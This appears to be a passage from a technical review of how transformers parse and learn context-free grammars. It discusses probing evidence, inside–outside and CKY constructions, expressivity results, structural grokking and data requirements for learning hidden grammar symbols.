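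The distance-only and uniform models are the biggest difficulty for this account. Their attention is the same for every string, so it cannot single out the ends of spans. Yet the probes recover the nonterminals of cfg3f from them as accurately as from the relative model. At level 2, accuracy is 93.9% for the distance-only model and 93.5% for the other two. The model can therefore compute the information the full probe recovers without retrieving it from the nearest span end. Feed-forward layers can evidently build the tree from averages with fixed weights, much as Wen and colleagues' network could recover a stack from uniform attention. The relative model still completes strings more accurately, so attention that depends on the string must help with something, plausibly retrieval from span ends.

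The attention pattern could also have causes unrelated to parsing. Subtracting the average for each distance does not correct for heads that give some tokens more weight than others. In cfg3f, six of the ten rules that produce tokens begin with a 3, and only one ends with a 3. A head that gave less weight to 3s would therefore seem to favor the ends of spans. This could not easily explain why attention falls with the number of spans in between, but it could account for part of the extra attention to span ends.

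A more basic limitation is that the evidence is correlational, so the models may not use what the probes read, as Sharma and colleagues argued for nesting depth. Testing the account would require changing a stored nonterminal and seeing whether the next token changes as the grammar requires. Three more sets of rules in cfg3f would allow this:

- 10 → 8 9 9, 9 7 9 or 7 9 9
- 11 → 8 8, 9 7 or 9 7 7
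- 12 → 7 9 7, 9 8 or 8 8 9

Suppose a 7 has just ended. If the symbol before it was a 9 at the start of a larger span, another 7 may follow, as in 9 7 7, so the next token may be a 2. If the symbol before it was an 8, the 7 must begin a new span, because no rule contains 8 7. A 9 must then follow, and a 9 never begins with a 2. To test whether the model uses the stored symbol, a researcher could copy the vector at the end of the earlier symbol from a run where that symbol is an 8 into a run where it is a 9. If the model uses it, the probability of a 2 should fall almost to zero. Cutting the attention link between the two span ends would test the retrieval step. As a control, the researcher could cut an equally strong link to a token inside a span.

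Even a successful intervention would not show which algorithm the model runs. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that the same table can be filled in exponentially many ways, because the parser can try cuts in any order, stop early and split long rules differently. They call identifying a model's specific version "nearly impossible" and do not attempt it. This makes their claim hard to refute, since a model that doesn't match one version of the program might still match another.

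Methods outside this family would leave similar traces. For example, a parser that keeps only a few of the most likely partial trees as it reads would also store nonterminals at span ends and look back to earlier ends. A probe for entries outside the parse tree could help distinguish this method from dynamic programming. In `x y x y y`, a full table contains a P from position 2 to position 4, although neither tree does. If a model reliably encoded such entries, even when they were unlikely to lead to a valid tree, that would be much stronger evidence for dynamic programming. Their absence would not rule it out, because an efficient program can skip spans that don't lead to a valid tree.

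An early version of *Physics of Language Models* argued that the models learn "by implementing standard dynamic programming". The published version (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2025) more cautiously describes attention patterns that "align closely" with the flow of information in such algorithms. Two later papers state the finding more strongly. *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (2026) cites the probes as showing that transformers "simulate a dynamic program". *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) cites *Physics of Language Models*, along with work by Zhao and colleagues, as showing that transformers approximately implement the inside algorithm, the probability-weighted form of the table. The experiments do not establish either of these stronger claims. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via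 bounded-depth grammars* (2026) constructs transformers that do run the bottom-up program, an existence proof like the earlier ones for brackets.

It is also unclear how the results carry over to other models and grammars. Allen-Zhu and Li ran each training experiment only once, so they cannot say how much the internal mechanism varies between seeds. In some bracket models, it varied considerably. Their layered grammars make the analysis unusually simple. No symbol appears at two levels, and every token is at the same depth. A span at one level begins where the previous one ended, so the model does not have to store its starting position separately. The grammars have no recursion, so no symbol can contain itself, whereas an English clause can contain another clause.

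The researchers addressed part of this concern with 15 grammars in which a symbol may also be replaced by a single symbol, so branches vary in length. The models learned all of them well. Ten of these grammars, like the small grammar above, often allow several trees for the same string, so the probe has no single correct nonterminal to predict. For the other five, the researchers kept generating grammars until a few sample strings each had only one tree, and the probes gave similar results on these. The probing evidence therefore covers only ambiguity that the rest of the string resolves.

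Part 4.1 of the same series, *Physics of Language Models* (2025), uses cfg3f to compare architectures and adds a deeper grammar, cfg3k, whose strings are twice as long and take eight times as much computation to parse. It describes the task as one that "requires dynamic programming to resolve ambiguity". Dynamic programming is the standard solution, but a model could succeed on most strings with a different or approximate method, especially since the grammars have a fixed depth and parsing them rarely requires considering every alternative.

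## Standard parsing algorithms and what transformers can run

The claim that transformers run a parsing algorithm can mean that suitable weights exist, that training finds them, or that a trained model's vectors contain the quantities the algorithm computes. As with brackets, each claim needs its own evidence. The constructions below address only whether suitable weights exist. A model too small to run one of these constructions might still run a more compact version.

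### Inside and outside probabilities

The table of spans in the previous section records whether a symbol can produce a span. In a probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG), each rule also has a probability, and the probability of a tree is the product of the probabilities of its rules. The inside–outside algorithm computes two numbers for every span and symbol:

- The inside probability is the chance that the symbol produces exactly the tokens in the span.
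- The outside probability is the chance that the grammar produces the rest of the string, with the symbol standing in place of the span.

Inside probabilities follow the same recurrence as DP(i, j, a), with sums and products in place of yes and no:

inside(i, j, a) = sum over rules a → b c and cuts k of P(a → b c) × inside(i, k, b) × inside(k, j, c)

Outside probabilities start at 1 for the root and work down. If a is the left child of b, its outside probability includes the outside probability of b and the inside probability of a's sibling c:

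P(b → a c) × inside(j, m, c) × outside(i, m, b)

The algorithm adds up these terms for every rule and every sibling span, on the left as well as the right.

Take the small grammar from the previous section, and suppose that P becomes `x y` with probability 3/4 and `x y x` with probability 1/4, while the two rules for Q are equally likely. For the string `x y x y y`, some of the values are:

| Symbol and span | Inside | Outside | Product | Product ÷ string's probability |
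|---|---|---|---|---|
| P over tokens 1–2 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 3/8 | 3/4 |
| P over tokens 1–3 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| P over tokens 3–4 | 3/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The product of the inside and outside probabilities is the probability that the grammar generates this string with that symbol over that span. Dividing it by the probability of the whole string, 1/2, gives the span's score, which is the probability that the span belongs to the tree. The P over tokens 3–4, which caused the greedy parser's error, has a high inside probability, but its outside probability is zero because no tree for the whole string contains it. A parser can choose the tree whose spans have the highest total score.

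### Filling in a masked word

Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023), in *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, connect the inside–outside algorithm to filling in masked words, the task that encoders such as BERT train on. The outside probability of a one-word span depends only on the other words, so the algorithm can compute it even when the word is missing. The probability of a word w in the gap is then

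sum over symbols a of outside(gap, a) × P(a → w), divided by the sum of outside(gap, a)

Suppose only a noun or a verb fits the gap, with outside probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01. If 2% of nouns and 0.1% of verbs are "dog", the probability of "dog" is (0.03 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.001) / 0.04, or about 1.5%.

These are the true probabilities under the grammar, and no predictor can achieve a lower average cross-entropy than one that outputs them. The inside–outside algorithm is therefore optimal for predicting masked words in text from a PCFG. But any other method that gives the same probabilities has the same loss, so a model can reach the optimum without running inside–outside.

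### A transformer that runs inside–outside

Zhao and colleagues construct an encoder with 2L − 1 layers that runs the algorithm exactly on sentences of up to L words. The first L − 1 layers compute inside probabilities, one span length per layer, starting with two-word spans. The next layer prepares the outside calculation, and the rest compute outside probabilities from the longest spans to the shortest.

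In the simpler of the two versions, the vector at each position stores the probabilities for every span that starts or ends there. An attention head computes an inside probability by combining the vectors at the two ends of the span. Its query matrix contains the rule probabilities for one nonterminal, arranged so that the attention score equals the whole sum in the inside recurrence. Softmax would rescale this score, so the construction uses a ReLU instead.

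This version needs four heads per nonterminal in every layer. The other version needs one, because it stores each inside probability only at the end of its span and the head adds up the contributions from all possible split points.

For a grammar with 1,600 nonterminals derived from the Penn Treebank and a 25-word sentence, even the smaller version has 49 layers, 1,600 heads per layer and 80,000 numbers per vector. BERT has 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and 768 numbers per vector.

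To shrink the network, Zhao and colleagues kept only the 45 most frequent nonterminals that produce words and a few of those that produce phrases. Because the probabilities of different phrase types are correlated, they could then use a linear map to compress the 20 probabilities for each span into 15 or 10 numbers. The network needs one head for each number.

The table shows how these approximations affect the algorithm. F1 combines the share of predicted spans that are correct with the share of correct spans that the parser finds. The F1 scores are averages over treebank sentences, and the perplexities are for masked words in sentences generated by the grammar.

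| Phrase nonterminals kept | F1 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 78.8 | 50.8 |
| 40 most frequent | 75.4 | 54.1 |
| 20 most frequent | 71.9 | 55.2 |
| 20, compressed to 15 numbers | 71.3 | 55.5 |
| 20, compressed to 10 numbers | 65.3 | 57.1 |
| 10 most frequent | 60.3 | 59.6 |

A trivial parser that always branches to the right scores below 40. With 15 heads, the network needs 1,275 numbers per vector for a 25-word sentence, which is fairly close to BERT. But it needs 51 layers, and Zhao and colleagues say they don't know how to reduce this number. The scores come from running the approximate algorithm, not from a trained transformer.

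### What trained masked models contain

Zhao and colleagues generated 10 million sentences from the English PCFG and trained encoders to fill in masked words. The sentences follow English syntax but have no coherent meaning, so the models could not learn to infer the parse tree from meaning.

One set of probes was used to try to recover the parse tree by predicting how the tree's depth changes at each word. On generated sentences, a small neural-network probe of the 12-layer model reached an F1 of 73.7, while the inside–outside algorithm with the true grammar reached 81.6. The same type of probe reached only 39.1 on the vectors that enter the first layer.

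That baseline may exaggerate the importance of the trained layers. The probe scored 62.7 when given the initial vectors of a word and its two neighbors, without any trained attention, so much of the tree can be predicted from three adjacent words. F1 also weights all spans equally, and most spans are short, so a parser can score fairly well while missing the larger structure.

A second set of probes predicted each span's normalized probability from the vectors of its first and last words. As a control, the researchers assigned a random number to every pair of words and trained probes to predict it. The table shows the correlations on treebank sentences for the 12-layer model.

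| Span length in words | Linear probe | Linear, random numbers | Neural probe | Neural, random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.68 |

For short spans, both probes do much better on the real probabilities than on random numbers. For ten-word spans, the linear probe does worse on the real probabilities than on random numbers, and the neural probe's advantage shrinks to 0.09. The neural probe ranks ten-word spans poorly (rank correlation 0.43). Most long spans have probabilities near zero, and the probe mainly distinguishes the few likely spans from the rest. These results are good evidence that the models encode local syntax, but weaker evidence that they encode the full set of probabilities.

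Other results suggest that the models don't run the construction. A three-layer model predicted masked words about as well as the 12-layer model (perplexity 105.8 versus 106.7), although it has far too few layers to handle one span length at a time. In all the models with enough layers, linear probes recovered almost as much of the tree from layer 3 or 4 as from any later layer. Attention generally reached farther in later layers, as the construction would suggest, but each layer mixed short and long distances.

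Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the models may use "some mechanism far from the Inside-Outside algorithm" that happens to contain the same information.

### Training a transformer to output parses

A more direct way to test whether training leads to a parsing algorithm is to train a model on the algorithm's output. *Approximating CKY with Transformers* (Khalighinejad, Liu and Wiseman, 2023) does this for CKY, a standard parser named after John Cocke, Tadao Kasami and Daniel Younger. CKY uses the inside recurrence with a maximum in place of the sum, so it finds the most probable tree.

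The model is an encoder with a small classifier on top. For each span, the classifier takes half of the vector at each end and outputs either a nonterminal or a label for spans that are not in the tree. It labels each span independently, so the computation grows as the square of the sentence length, compared with the cube for CKY.

Starting from a pretrained BERT model, this approach reached an F1 of 95.6 on English treebank data, compared with 95.5 for a parser that ran a version of CKY on top of the same BERT model, and it was about twice as fast. It was slightly better on Korean, slightly worse on German and 1.6 points worse on Chinese.

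These scores don't show that the model approximates CKY, because people annotated the treebank trees, and those trees aren't necessarily the most probable ones under any grammar. Khalighinejad and colleagues therefore generated random PCFGs with 20 nonterminals and trained models on about 200,000 sentences, each paired with the tree that CKY found. They measured ambiguity as the average negative log probability of a tree given its sentence. If the logarithms are natural, exponentiating this average gives the equivalent number of equally likely trees.

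| | 100 rules | 400 rules | 800 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | 0.35 | 3.99 | 9.74 |
| Equally likely trees | 1.4 | 54 | 17,000 |
| F1, standard transformer | 98.3 | 87.9 | 74.8 |
| F1, same weights in every layer | 98.6 | 89.9 | 79.9 |
| F1, same weights and gradients | 99.1 | 91.1 | 81.8 |

CKY finds a best tree no matter how ambiguous the grammar is, but the standard transformer's F1 fell from 98.3 to 74.8 with greater ambiguity. A lack of training data probably doesn't explain the drop, since the researchers added sentences until accuracy stopped improving. The test sentences were also no longer than the training sentences, so the drop is not a failure to generalize to longer sentences.

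Low F1 scores on ambiguous grammars are not just due to the model choosing trees that are almost as probable as the reference trees. Khalighinejad and colleagues compared the log probabilities of the two. With 800 rules, the log probability of the standard transformer's tree was lower by an average of 0.45 per rule, so each rule was typically about 1.6 times less probable. With 100 rules, the difference was 0.04.

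Two changes that made the model more like CKY helped. The first was using the same weights in every layer, which lets the network repeat one operation, as a recursive algorithm does. The second was predicting spans from gradients. In CKY, slightly raising the score of a span raises the score of the best tree only if that tree contains the span, so the gradient of the best score identifies the tree. The modified model similarly computes a single score for the sentence, then predicts spans from the gradients of that score with respect to its internal vectors.

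The results are strong evidence that these models did not learn exact CKY, but Khalighinejad and colleagues note that other architectures or training losses might do better. Part of the problem may be that the models label each span independently, which can mix pieces of two trees when both are almost equally likely.

The results are also consistent with Allen-Zhu and Li's findings. Their models learned to predict tokens rather than trees, and in the grammars Allen-Zhu and Li probed, the rest of the string usually resolved the ambiguity. In the random grammars, thousands of trees may remain plausible after the last word.

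### Repeated layers and blank tokens

If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can recognize every context-free language on strings of arbitrary length. Hahn's separate limit doesn't depend on a conjecture, but it applies only to hard attention.

*Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* avoids the limit by repeating a block of layers more times for longer strings and adding blank tokens after the string. The vectors at these tokens serve as working memory. The table shows how many repetitions and blank tokens are enough for a string of N tokens, ignoring constant factors.

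| Grammar | Repetitions | Blank tokens | Blank tokens for N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any context-free grammar | log N | N⁶ | 1 trillion |
| Unambiguous | (log N)² | N³ | 1 million |
| Unambiguous, at most one nonterminal on the right of each rule | log N | N² | 10,000 |

The figures assume that some heads can attend in both directions. If every head has a causal mask, the construction needs N times as many blank tokens.

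The network needs only about 2 log N repetitions for N tokens because it splits the tree into pieces and checks them in parallel. Every tree has a node whose removal leaves pieces no more than about half as large. The network checks the part below this node and, at the same time, the rest of the tree with a hole where that part was. It then splits and checks each piece in the same way. Building the tree one level at a time could take almost N repetitions, because a lopsided tree can have almost N levels.

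The holes greatly increase the memory required. A tree with a hole has four endpoints, two for its span and two for the hole, so there are about N⁴ possibilities. Each has about N² possible places for the next cut, and the network needs a blank token for every combination, or about N⁶ in total. An outside probability also describes a tree with a hole, but that tree always covers the whole string, so only the hole's two endpoints vary.

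In an unambiguous grammar, every string has at most one tree, and the network can use the ordinary table entries DP(i, j, a) without holes. When a rule could combine two smaller spans into a larger one and the network has already confirmed one of them, the larger span depends only on the other, so the network links their two entries. These links can form long chains, but because the grammar is unambiguous, there is at most one path between any two entries, which lets the network resolve all the chains in about log N repetitions. It has to build the links and resolve the chains about log N times, for a total of about (log N)² repetitions.

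If each rule also has at most one nonterminal on its right-hand side, as in a grammar for palindromes, one of the two smaller spans is always a single token. The network can check that span immediately, so one round of links is enough.

The paper also reports an experiment in which models were trained to classify strings of up to 50 tokens and tested on strings of up to 500. Their middle block had two layers, which ran either once or about log N times. The table gives the best accuracy from five seeds, in percent.

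| Language | Block runs once | Block repeats | Block repeats, with blank tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bracket type, no depth limit | 85 | 86 | 86 |
| Two bracket types, no depth limit | 83 | 84 | 87 |
| Palindromes | 68 | 67 | 72 |
| Boolean formulas, operators between operands | 80 | 78 | 81 |
| Boolean formulas, operators after operands | 67 | 75 | 75 |

The largest gain was on Boolean formulas with operators after the operands, such as `1 0 or`. The proof shows that repeated layers can evaluate these formulas perfectly without any blank tokens, but the trained models reached only 75%. Training on short strings didn't find the weights that work on long ones. The experiment used only about N blank tokens, so it does not test the constructions that need N² or more.

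The paper's theorem shows that a parallel parser can work with the kinds of quantities found in the probing studies of Allen-Zhu and Li and of Zhao and colleagues. The paper argues that the theorem unifies these results, but the probed models had no blank tokens to use as memory, so they could not have been running this construction.

### Grammars of fixed depth

Parsing takes fewer resources when the grammar limits the height of the tree. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* studies grammars without recursion in which every path from the root to a token has the same length d. It constructs a decoder that predicts the next token from the earlier ones, using d transformer blocks followed by 5d + 7 feed-forward layers.

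The number of layers depends on the depth of the grammar, not on the length of the string. If d is 6 and every rule produces three symbols, the strings have 729 tokens and the decoder needs 43 layers. Zhao and colleagues' encoder would need 1,457 layers for strings of that length, though that encoder also works for recursive grammars.

The construction handles each possible tree shape (a parse tree without its labels) separately. The shape determines where every span begins and ends, so the attention weights can depend on positions alone. Each shape has its own head in every block and its own d entries in every vector, one for each level of the tree.

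In each block, the attention head collects the children of a span. The feed-forward layer then acts as a lookup table with at most one neuron per rule, matching the children to a rule and writing a number representing the parent into the entry for the next level up. This number plays the role of DP(i, j, a) = 1.

The remaining feed-forward layers work down from the root to find the next token. At each level, they have one neuron per symbol, whose value is 1 if that symbol can come next and 0 if it can't. These neurons correspond to the second table in the previous section, DP₂(j, a).

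In an example from the paper, the first seven tokens reduce to a finished level-3 symbol, a finished level-2 symbol and one leftover token. Only one level-3 symbol can follow the finished one. This second level-3 symbol starts with the finished level-2 symbol, and only one level-2 symbol can come next within it. Given the leftover token, two tokens can legally follow. The network can make the total probability it assigns to illegal tokens as small as desired, but it does not reproduce the true probabilities of the legal ones.

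The main drawback is that the number of heads and the width of the vectors both grow in proportion to the number of shapes. If d is 6 and every nonterminal can have either two or three children, there are about 10⁸⁸ shapes. The theorem also requires all the rules for a given nonterminal to have the same length, so it doesn't apply to cfg3f, where a 7 can become either `2 2 1` or `3 2`.

The paper presents its construction as a theoretical framework for Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, but the models in those experiments had only 768 numbers per vector, so they must have encoded the grammar much more compactly than the construction does. According to the paper, it is still unknown how training produces such compact encodings.

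## How grammatical structure is learned during training

The constructions in the previous sections show that suitable weights exist, but a model has to learn them from strings alone. It can reach high accuracy on familiar strings well before it can handle new structures.

### Delayed generalization

Murty and colleagues trained transformers with 2 to 10 layers on 200,000 strings from Dyck(20, 10), using ten seeds and 400,000 training steps. They tested the models on strings whose order of opening and closing brackets never occurred in training. Accuracy on familiar structures levelled off, but accuracy on new ones kept rising long afterward, so anyone who stopped training at the plateau would have underestimated what the models could learn. They call this late improvement structural grokking, after "grokking", in which a network starts to succeed on new examples long after it has mastered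 its training examples.

The delay also appeared in two tasks with sentences from an artificial English grammar. One is to turn a statement into a question:

- "The cat will chase the dogs that can sing" becomes "Will the cat chase the dogs that can sing?"
- "The cat that can sing will sleep" becomes "Will the cat that can sing sleep?"

Moving the first auxiliary verb to the front forms a correct question from the first sentence but not from the second, where the main clause's auxiliary has to move. The training questions fit both rules, but the test questions fit only the hierarchical rule of moving the main clause's auxiliary. The other task, changing verbs from past to present tense, similarly tests whether the model makes a verb agree with the nearest noun or with its subject.

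In these two tasks, models of intermediate depth generalized better than very shallow or very deep ones. Later studies followed Murty and colleagues in using six layers for questions and four for tense. The best depth for Dyck(20, 10) could differ.

*Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the delay and compared five training objectives. Only ordinary language modeling, which predicts every token in the input and output, consistently led to the hierarchical rule. Even then, accuracy on the questions and the tense task averaged about 75% over five seeds, with some seeds reaching 100%. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that hierarchical structure gives the simplest account of whole sentences, even if the linear rule is simpler for choosing one auxiliary.

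They also looked for both the hierarchical and the linear rule inside a single model by removing attention heads. After 15,000 steps, a model trained to form questions got 30% of the test questions right. One subset of its heads followed the hierarchical rule and got 100% right. Another got 0% right but still answered every familiar question correctly, as the linear rule would. The hierarchical subset could be found from about step 9,000, when the full model got only 5% right. Both subsets remained through most of training. Adding 10,000 training examples that fit only the hierarchical rule prevented the linear subset from forming.

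The search for the hierarchical subset used 100 test examples, so pruning might have assembled a rule that the full model was not using. The same search failed on untrained networks, which shows that pruning could not produce the rule without training, but the full trained model may still not have used it.

*Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) traced the delay to the training data. Besides the questions, the models were trained to copy statements, some of which had a clause in the middle, as in "The cat that can sing will sleep". None of the 50 random seeds learned the hierarchical rule when no statement had such a clause, but most did when every statement had one. When the two kinds of statement were mixed, test accuracy often swung during training, even though accuracy on familiar questions stayed perfect. The runs that stabilized ended with test accuracy near 0%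 or 100%.

Generalization also depended on the variety of sentence structures. When the copied statements had fewer than five different parse trees, models learned to handle those structures but not new ones. With 5 to 20 trees, training was unstable. With at least 50, models reliably learned a general rule. Qin and colleagues conclude that delayed generalization comes from competition between parts of the data that favor different solutions. When the data favor only one rule, the model learns it without the delay.

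This explanation may not apply to Dyck languages. Every Dyck string follows the same matching rule, so no obvious subset of the data favors a linear alternative. Competition between remembering common structures and learning a general rule seems more likely, but Qin and colleagues did not test models trained on brackets.

### Splitting the loss among subgrammars

A model might learn one part of a grammar before another, or all of them at once. To study this, Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2026), in *Unraveling Syntax*, divide a grammar into subgrammars. Here is a simplified version of one of their grammars:

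- S → A B
- A → a A b (probability 0.6) or c (0.4)
- B → x B (probability 0.8) or x (0.2)

An inner subgrammar starts from a nonterminal and includes every rule needed to expand it. The inner subgrammar for `A` generates `c`, `a c b`, `a a c b b` and so on. An outer subgrammar keeps the start symbol but drops some of the rules. For instance, without the rule `A → a A b`, the grammar generates only `c` followed by one or more `x`s.

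The training loss splits into contributions from the inner subgrammars. A language model's probability for a string is the product of its next-token probabilities, and taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. One can then group the terms by the subgrammar that produced each token. The same holds for the KL divergence, which is the part of the loss that training can remove:

divergence for S = contribution of A + contribution of B

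Each contribution is an average over everything that can come before that part of the string. Suppose two subgrammars each produce one token, x or y with equal probability. If a model gives x a probability of 3/4 in the first part, that part contributes 0.144. In the second part, the model gives the correct probabilities after an x but makes the same error after a y, so that part contributes half as much, 0.072, and the total is 0.216.

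When S can expand into different subgrammars, the sum also needs a term for the model's error in predicting which one comes next. The formula in the paper's proof omits this term. If S expanded into one of two equally likely subgrammars with no strings in common, the formula would give a perfect model a divergence of log 2 (about 0.69) instead of zero. The omission does not affect the example above, where both parts always occur.

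The result is simpler if the model is context-insensitive, meaning that it predicts a subgrammar's strings equally well whatever precedes them. Each contribution is then the subgrammar's own divergence multiplied by how often the subgrammar occurs. The model in the example is not context-insensitive, because its second prediction depends on the first token.

Recursion multiplies errors. If R is the average number of new S symbols that one expansion of S produces, and each expansion adds an average error of e, then

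total divergence = e / (1 − R)

In a grammar that replaces S with `x` with probability p and otherwise with `( S and S )`, each expansion produces R = 2(1 − p) new S symbols on average. If the model's error adds a divergence of e at each expansion, the expected total is e/(1 − R), which is 1.25e for p = 0.9 and 5e for p = 0.6. The total is larger for p = 0.6 because strings need four times as many expansions on average, giving the model more chances to make the same mistake. Small transformers trained on this grammar showed the expected sharp rise in divergence as p approached 0.5.

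### Learning subgrammars in parallel

Schulz and colleagues tracked each subgrammar's divergence in transformers with at most four layers and 32 numbers per vector. The divergences fell together throughout training, whether the subgrammars were side by side or nested. The models learned simple parts and the larger structures around them at the same time, rather than mastering the simple parts first.

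Splitting the loss into a sum does not explain why subgrammars are learned in parallel, because the terms could shrink one at a time. Schulz and colleagues prove parallel learning by also assuming that a gradient step that improves the model on one subgrammar never makes it worse on another. They did not test this assumption, but they believe it holds for their models because even small models may have more capacity than these tiny grammars require.

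Even under this assumption, the proof does not rule out long plateaus. A subgrammar with a very small gradient could remain almost unlearned for a long time without ever getting worse. "In parallel" therefore describes only the curves seen in these experiments.

Schulz and colleagues also tested whether it helps to pretrain on a subgrammar. They compared 30 seeds trained only on the full grammar with 30 trained first on a subgrammar and then on the full grammar, for the same total number of epochs. For a grammar resembling Python code, pretraining gave two-layer models a lower final loss, even though they spent fewer epochs on the full grammar. It did not help four-layer models. Models also retained what they had learned about the subgrammar, whether it appeared at the beginning, middle or end of a string.

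Training first on a subgrammar made the attention outputs of separately trained models more alike. Similarity was measured with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two models arrange the same tokens relative to each other and ignores rotations of the vectors. In two-layer models trained on the subgrammar for 20 epochs first, the average similarity of the attention outputs on strings from the full grammar was 0.303, compared with 0.249 in models without that early training. The similarity of the feed-forward outputs fell slightly, from 0.535 to 0.511. The early training thus affected which solution the models reached, but they still differed considerably.

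A low overall loss can hide failures on deep nesting. On a simple bracket grammar, prediction errors stayed low when the context grew longer but no deeper, and rose as nesting deepened. The models were therefore close to context-insensitive on typical strings but not on deeply nested ones.

### Finding hidden symbols through correlations

In *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics*, Jack Parley, Francesco Cagnetta and Matthieu Wyart propose a mechanism for how a model discovers nonterminals, the hidden symbols that never appear in the strings. Since the rules are context-free, two token pairs that come from the same hidden symbol should have the same statistical relation to the rest of the string.

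Suppose A can become `a b` or `c d`, and B can become `a d` or `c b`, with all four pairs equally common. The task is to predict whether the root symbol is 1 or 2. When A is present the root is 1 in 80% of strings, and when B is present it is 1 in 30%.

| Token pair | Strings with root 1 | Hidden symbol |
|---|---|---|
| `a b` | 80% | A |
| `c d` | 80% | A |
| `a d` | 30% | B |
| `c b` | 30% | B |

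A learner can recover A and B without labels by grouping pairs with equal percentages. Grouping single tokens would not work, because each of the four tokens occurs with root 1 in 55% of cases. The learner can then replace the pairs with A and B, group pairs of these symbols in the same way to find the next level, and repeat this up to the root.

Parley and colleagues extend this method to grammars where rules produce either two or three symbols, so the learner doesn't know where spans begin and end. Two neighboring tokens may form a complete pair, belong to a triple or lie on either side of a boundary. With a large vocabulary, complete pairs correlate much more strongly with the root than accidental pairs do, so the algorithm keeps only pairs whose correlation exceeds a threshold. For triples, it first subtracts the correlation due to the pairs inside them, then assigns each triple to the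 group whose correlations it matches best.

The algorithm then marks every span that its inferred rules could produce, much as a parser fills in the entries DP(i, j, a). Some of these spans do not belong to the true tree, but they are too weakly correlated with the root to disrupt the next round. Parley and colleagues prove that, given exact correlations, the algorithm recovers the rules in the limit of a large vocabulary, but not that gradient descent performs the same steps.

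### How much data each level needs

Real training sets give only estimates of correlations, and weak ones disappear in the sampling noise. For a tree with L levels and v symbols per level, Parley and colleagues predict that the number of training strings needed grows as

(2/p₂²)^(L−1) × v × m₃ × m₂^(L−1)

Here m₂ and m₃ are the numbers of two-symbol and three-symbol rules per nonterminal, and p₂ is the probability of using a two-symbol rule. If p₂ is 1/2, each additional level multiplies the data required by 8m₂ and the typical string length by 2.5. The data required therefore grows as a power of the string length, much more slowly than the number of possible strings, which grows exponentially.

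The researchers tested the prediction by training networks to identify the root at different vocabulary sizes v. The fraction f in the table is the share of all possible pairs and triples that some rule can produce. A larger f makes strings more ambiguous.

| Fraction f | Levels | Predicted growth in data | Networks that matched it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/v | 2 and 3 | v² | Convolutional networks and transformers |
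| 1/4 | 3 | v⁵ | Convolutional networks |
| 0.6 and 0.8 | 2 | v⁴ | Convolutional networks |

Dividing the size of the training set by the predicted amount brought the learning curves for different vocabularies together. In the most ambiguous grammars, several roots can fit the same string, and the networks reached the lowest possible loss. The results for transformers cover only the least ambiguous case. The match between the predicted and observed amounts of data is also indirect evidence for the mechanism, because another method that relies on the same correlations could need the same amount.

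Like cfg3f, all these grammars have uniform depth and no recursion, so the theory doesn't cover Dyck languages, whose brackets occur at many depths. The networks also received the correct root for every training string, which a language model never does.

*Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired* (Cagnetta and Wyart, 2024) had already shown how the mechanism could work without labels. Its models predict the last token of a string, which plays the role of the root. Token pairs that have the same correlations with the last token probably come from the same hidden symbol. All rules produce the same number of symbols, so the tree has a fixed shape and the model doesn't need to find span boundaries.

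Correlations with the last token weaken with distance, so longer-range structure needs more data. If each level has v symbols and each nonterminal has m rules, learning the structure up to level ℓ takes about v × m^(2ℓ−1) strings. The exponent is the number of rule choices that connect two tokens: one at their common ancestor and one on each side at every level below. The table gives the predictions for one of the experiments, with 32 symbols per level, 8 rules per nonterminal and strings of 8 tokens. They include a correction factor of 4/3 for the share of pairs the rules can produce.

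| Level | Preceding tokens the model can use | Training strings needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | About 340 |
| 2 | 3 | About 22,000 |
| 3 | 7 | About 1.4 million |

The last figure is about 2% of the grammar's 67 million possible strings. The test loss of trained transformers fell in steps at roughly the predicted sizes.

Cagnetta and Wyart found more direct evidence in convolutional networks. They changed the tokens produced by a hidden symbol without changing the symbol itself. Once the training set exceeded the predicted size, some internal vectors no longer changed with the tokens but still changed with the hidden symbol. The networks had evidently learned to represent the symbol regardless of which tokens it produced. However, their layers matched the tree's structure, which may have made this solution easier to learn than it would be for a transformer.

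### Level by level or all at once

The stages in these experiments depend on the amount of data. Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, found a similar order over training time. They trained four-layer encoders to fill in one masked token in 16-token strings generated by four-level trees. They compared the model's predictions with those of exact algorithms that account for correlations within small blocks of tokens but ignore some of the structure above them. The predictions first resembled those of the algorithm with the least structure, then matched those of algorithms that used progressively larger blocks. Using probes, they also found that each successive layer represented higher levels of the tree.

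Learning doesn't always proceed in stages during training. In *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages*, Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta (2026) trained two-layer transformers to predict the last of four tokens. The last two tokens share a parent, and the first two are connected to them only through the root. A grammar is sparse when a few of each nonterminal's rules have most of the probability, and dense when many rules have substantial probability.

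With dense grammars, models first learned to use the neighboring token, then plateaued before learning to use the other two. The number of steps needed to reach the first stage grew as V, the vocabulary size, and the number needed to reach the second grew as V³. With sparse grammars, models learned both relations together, in a time that grew roughly as √V.

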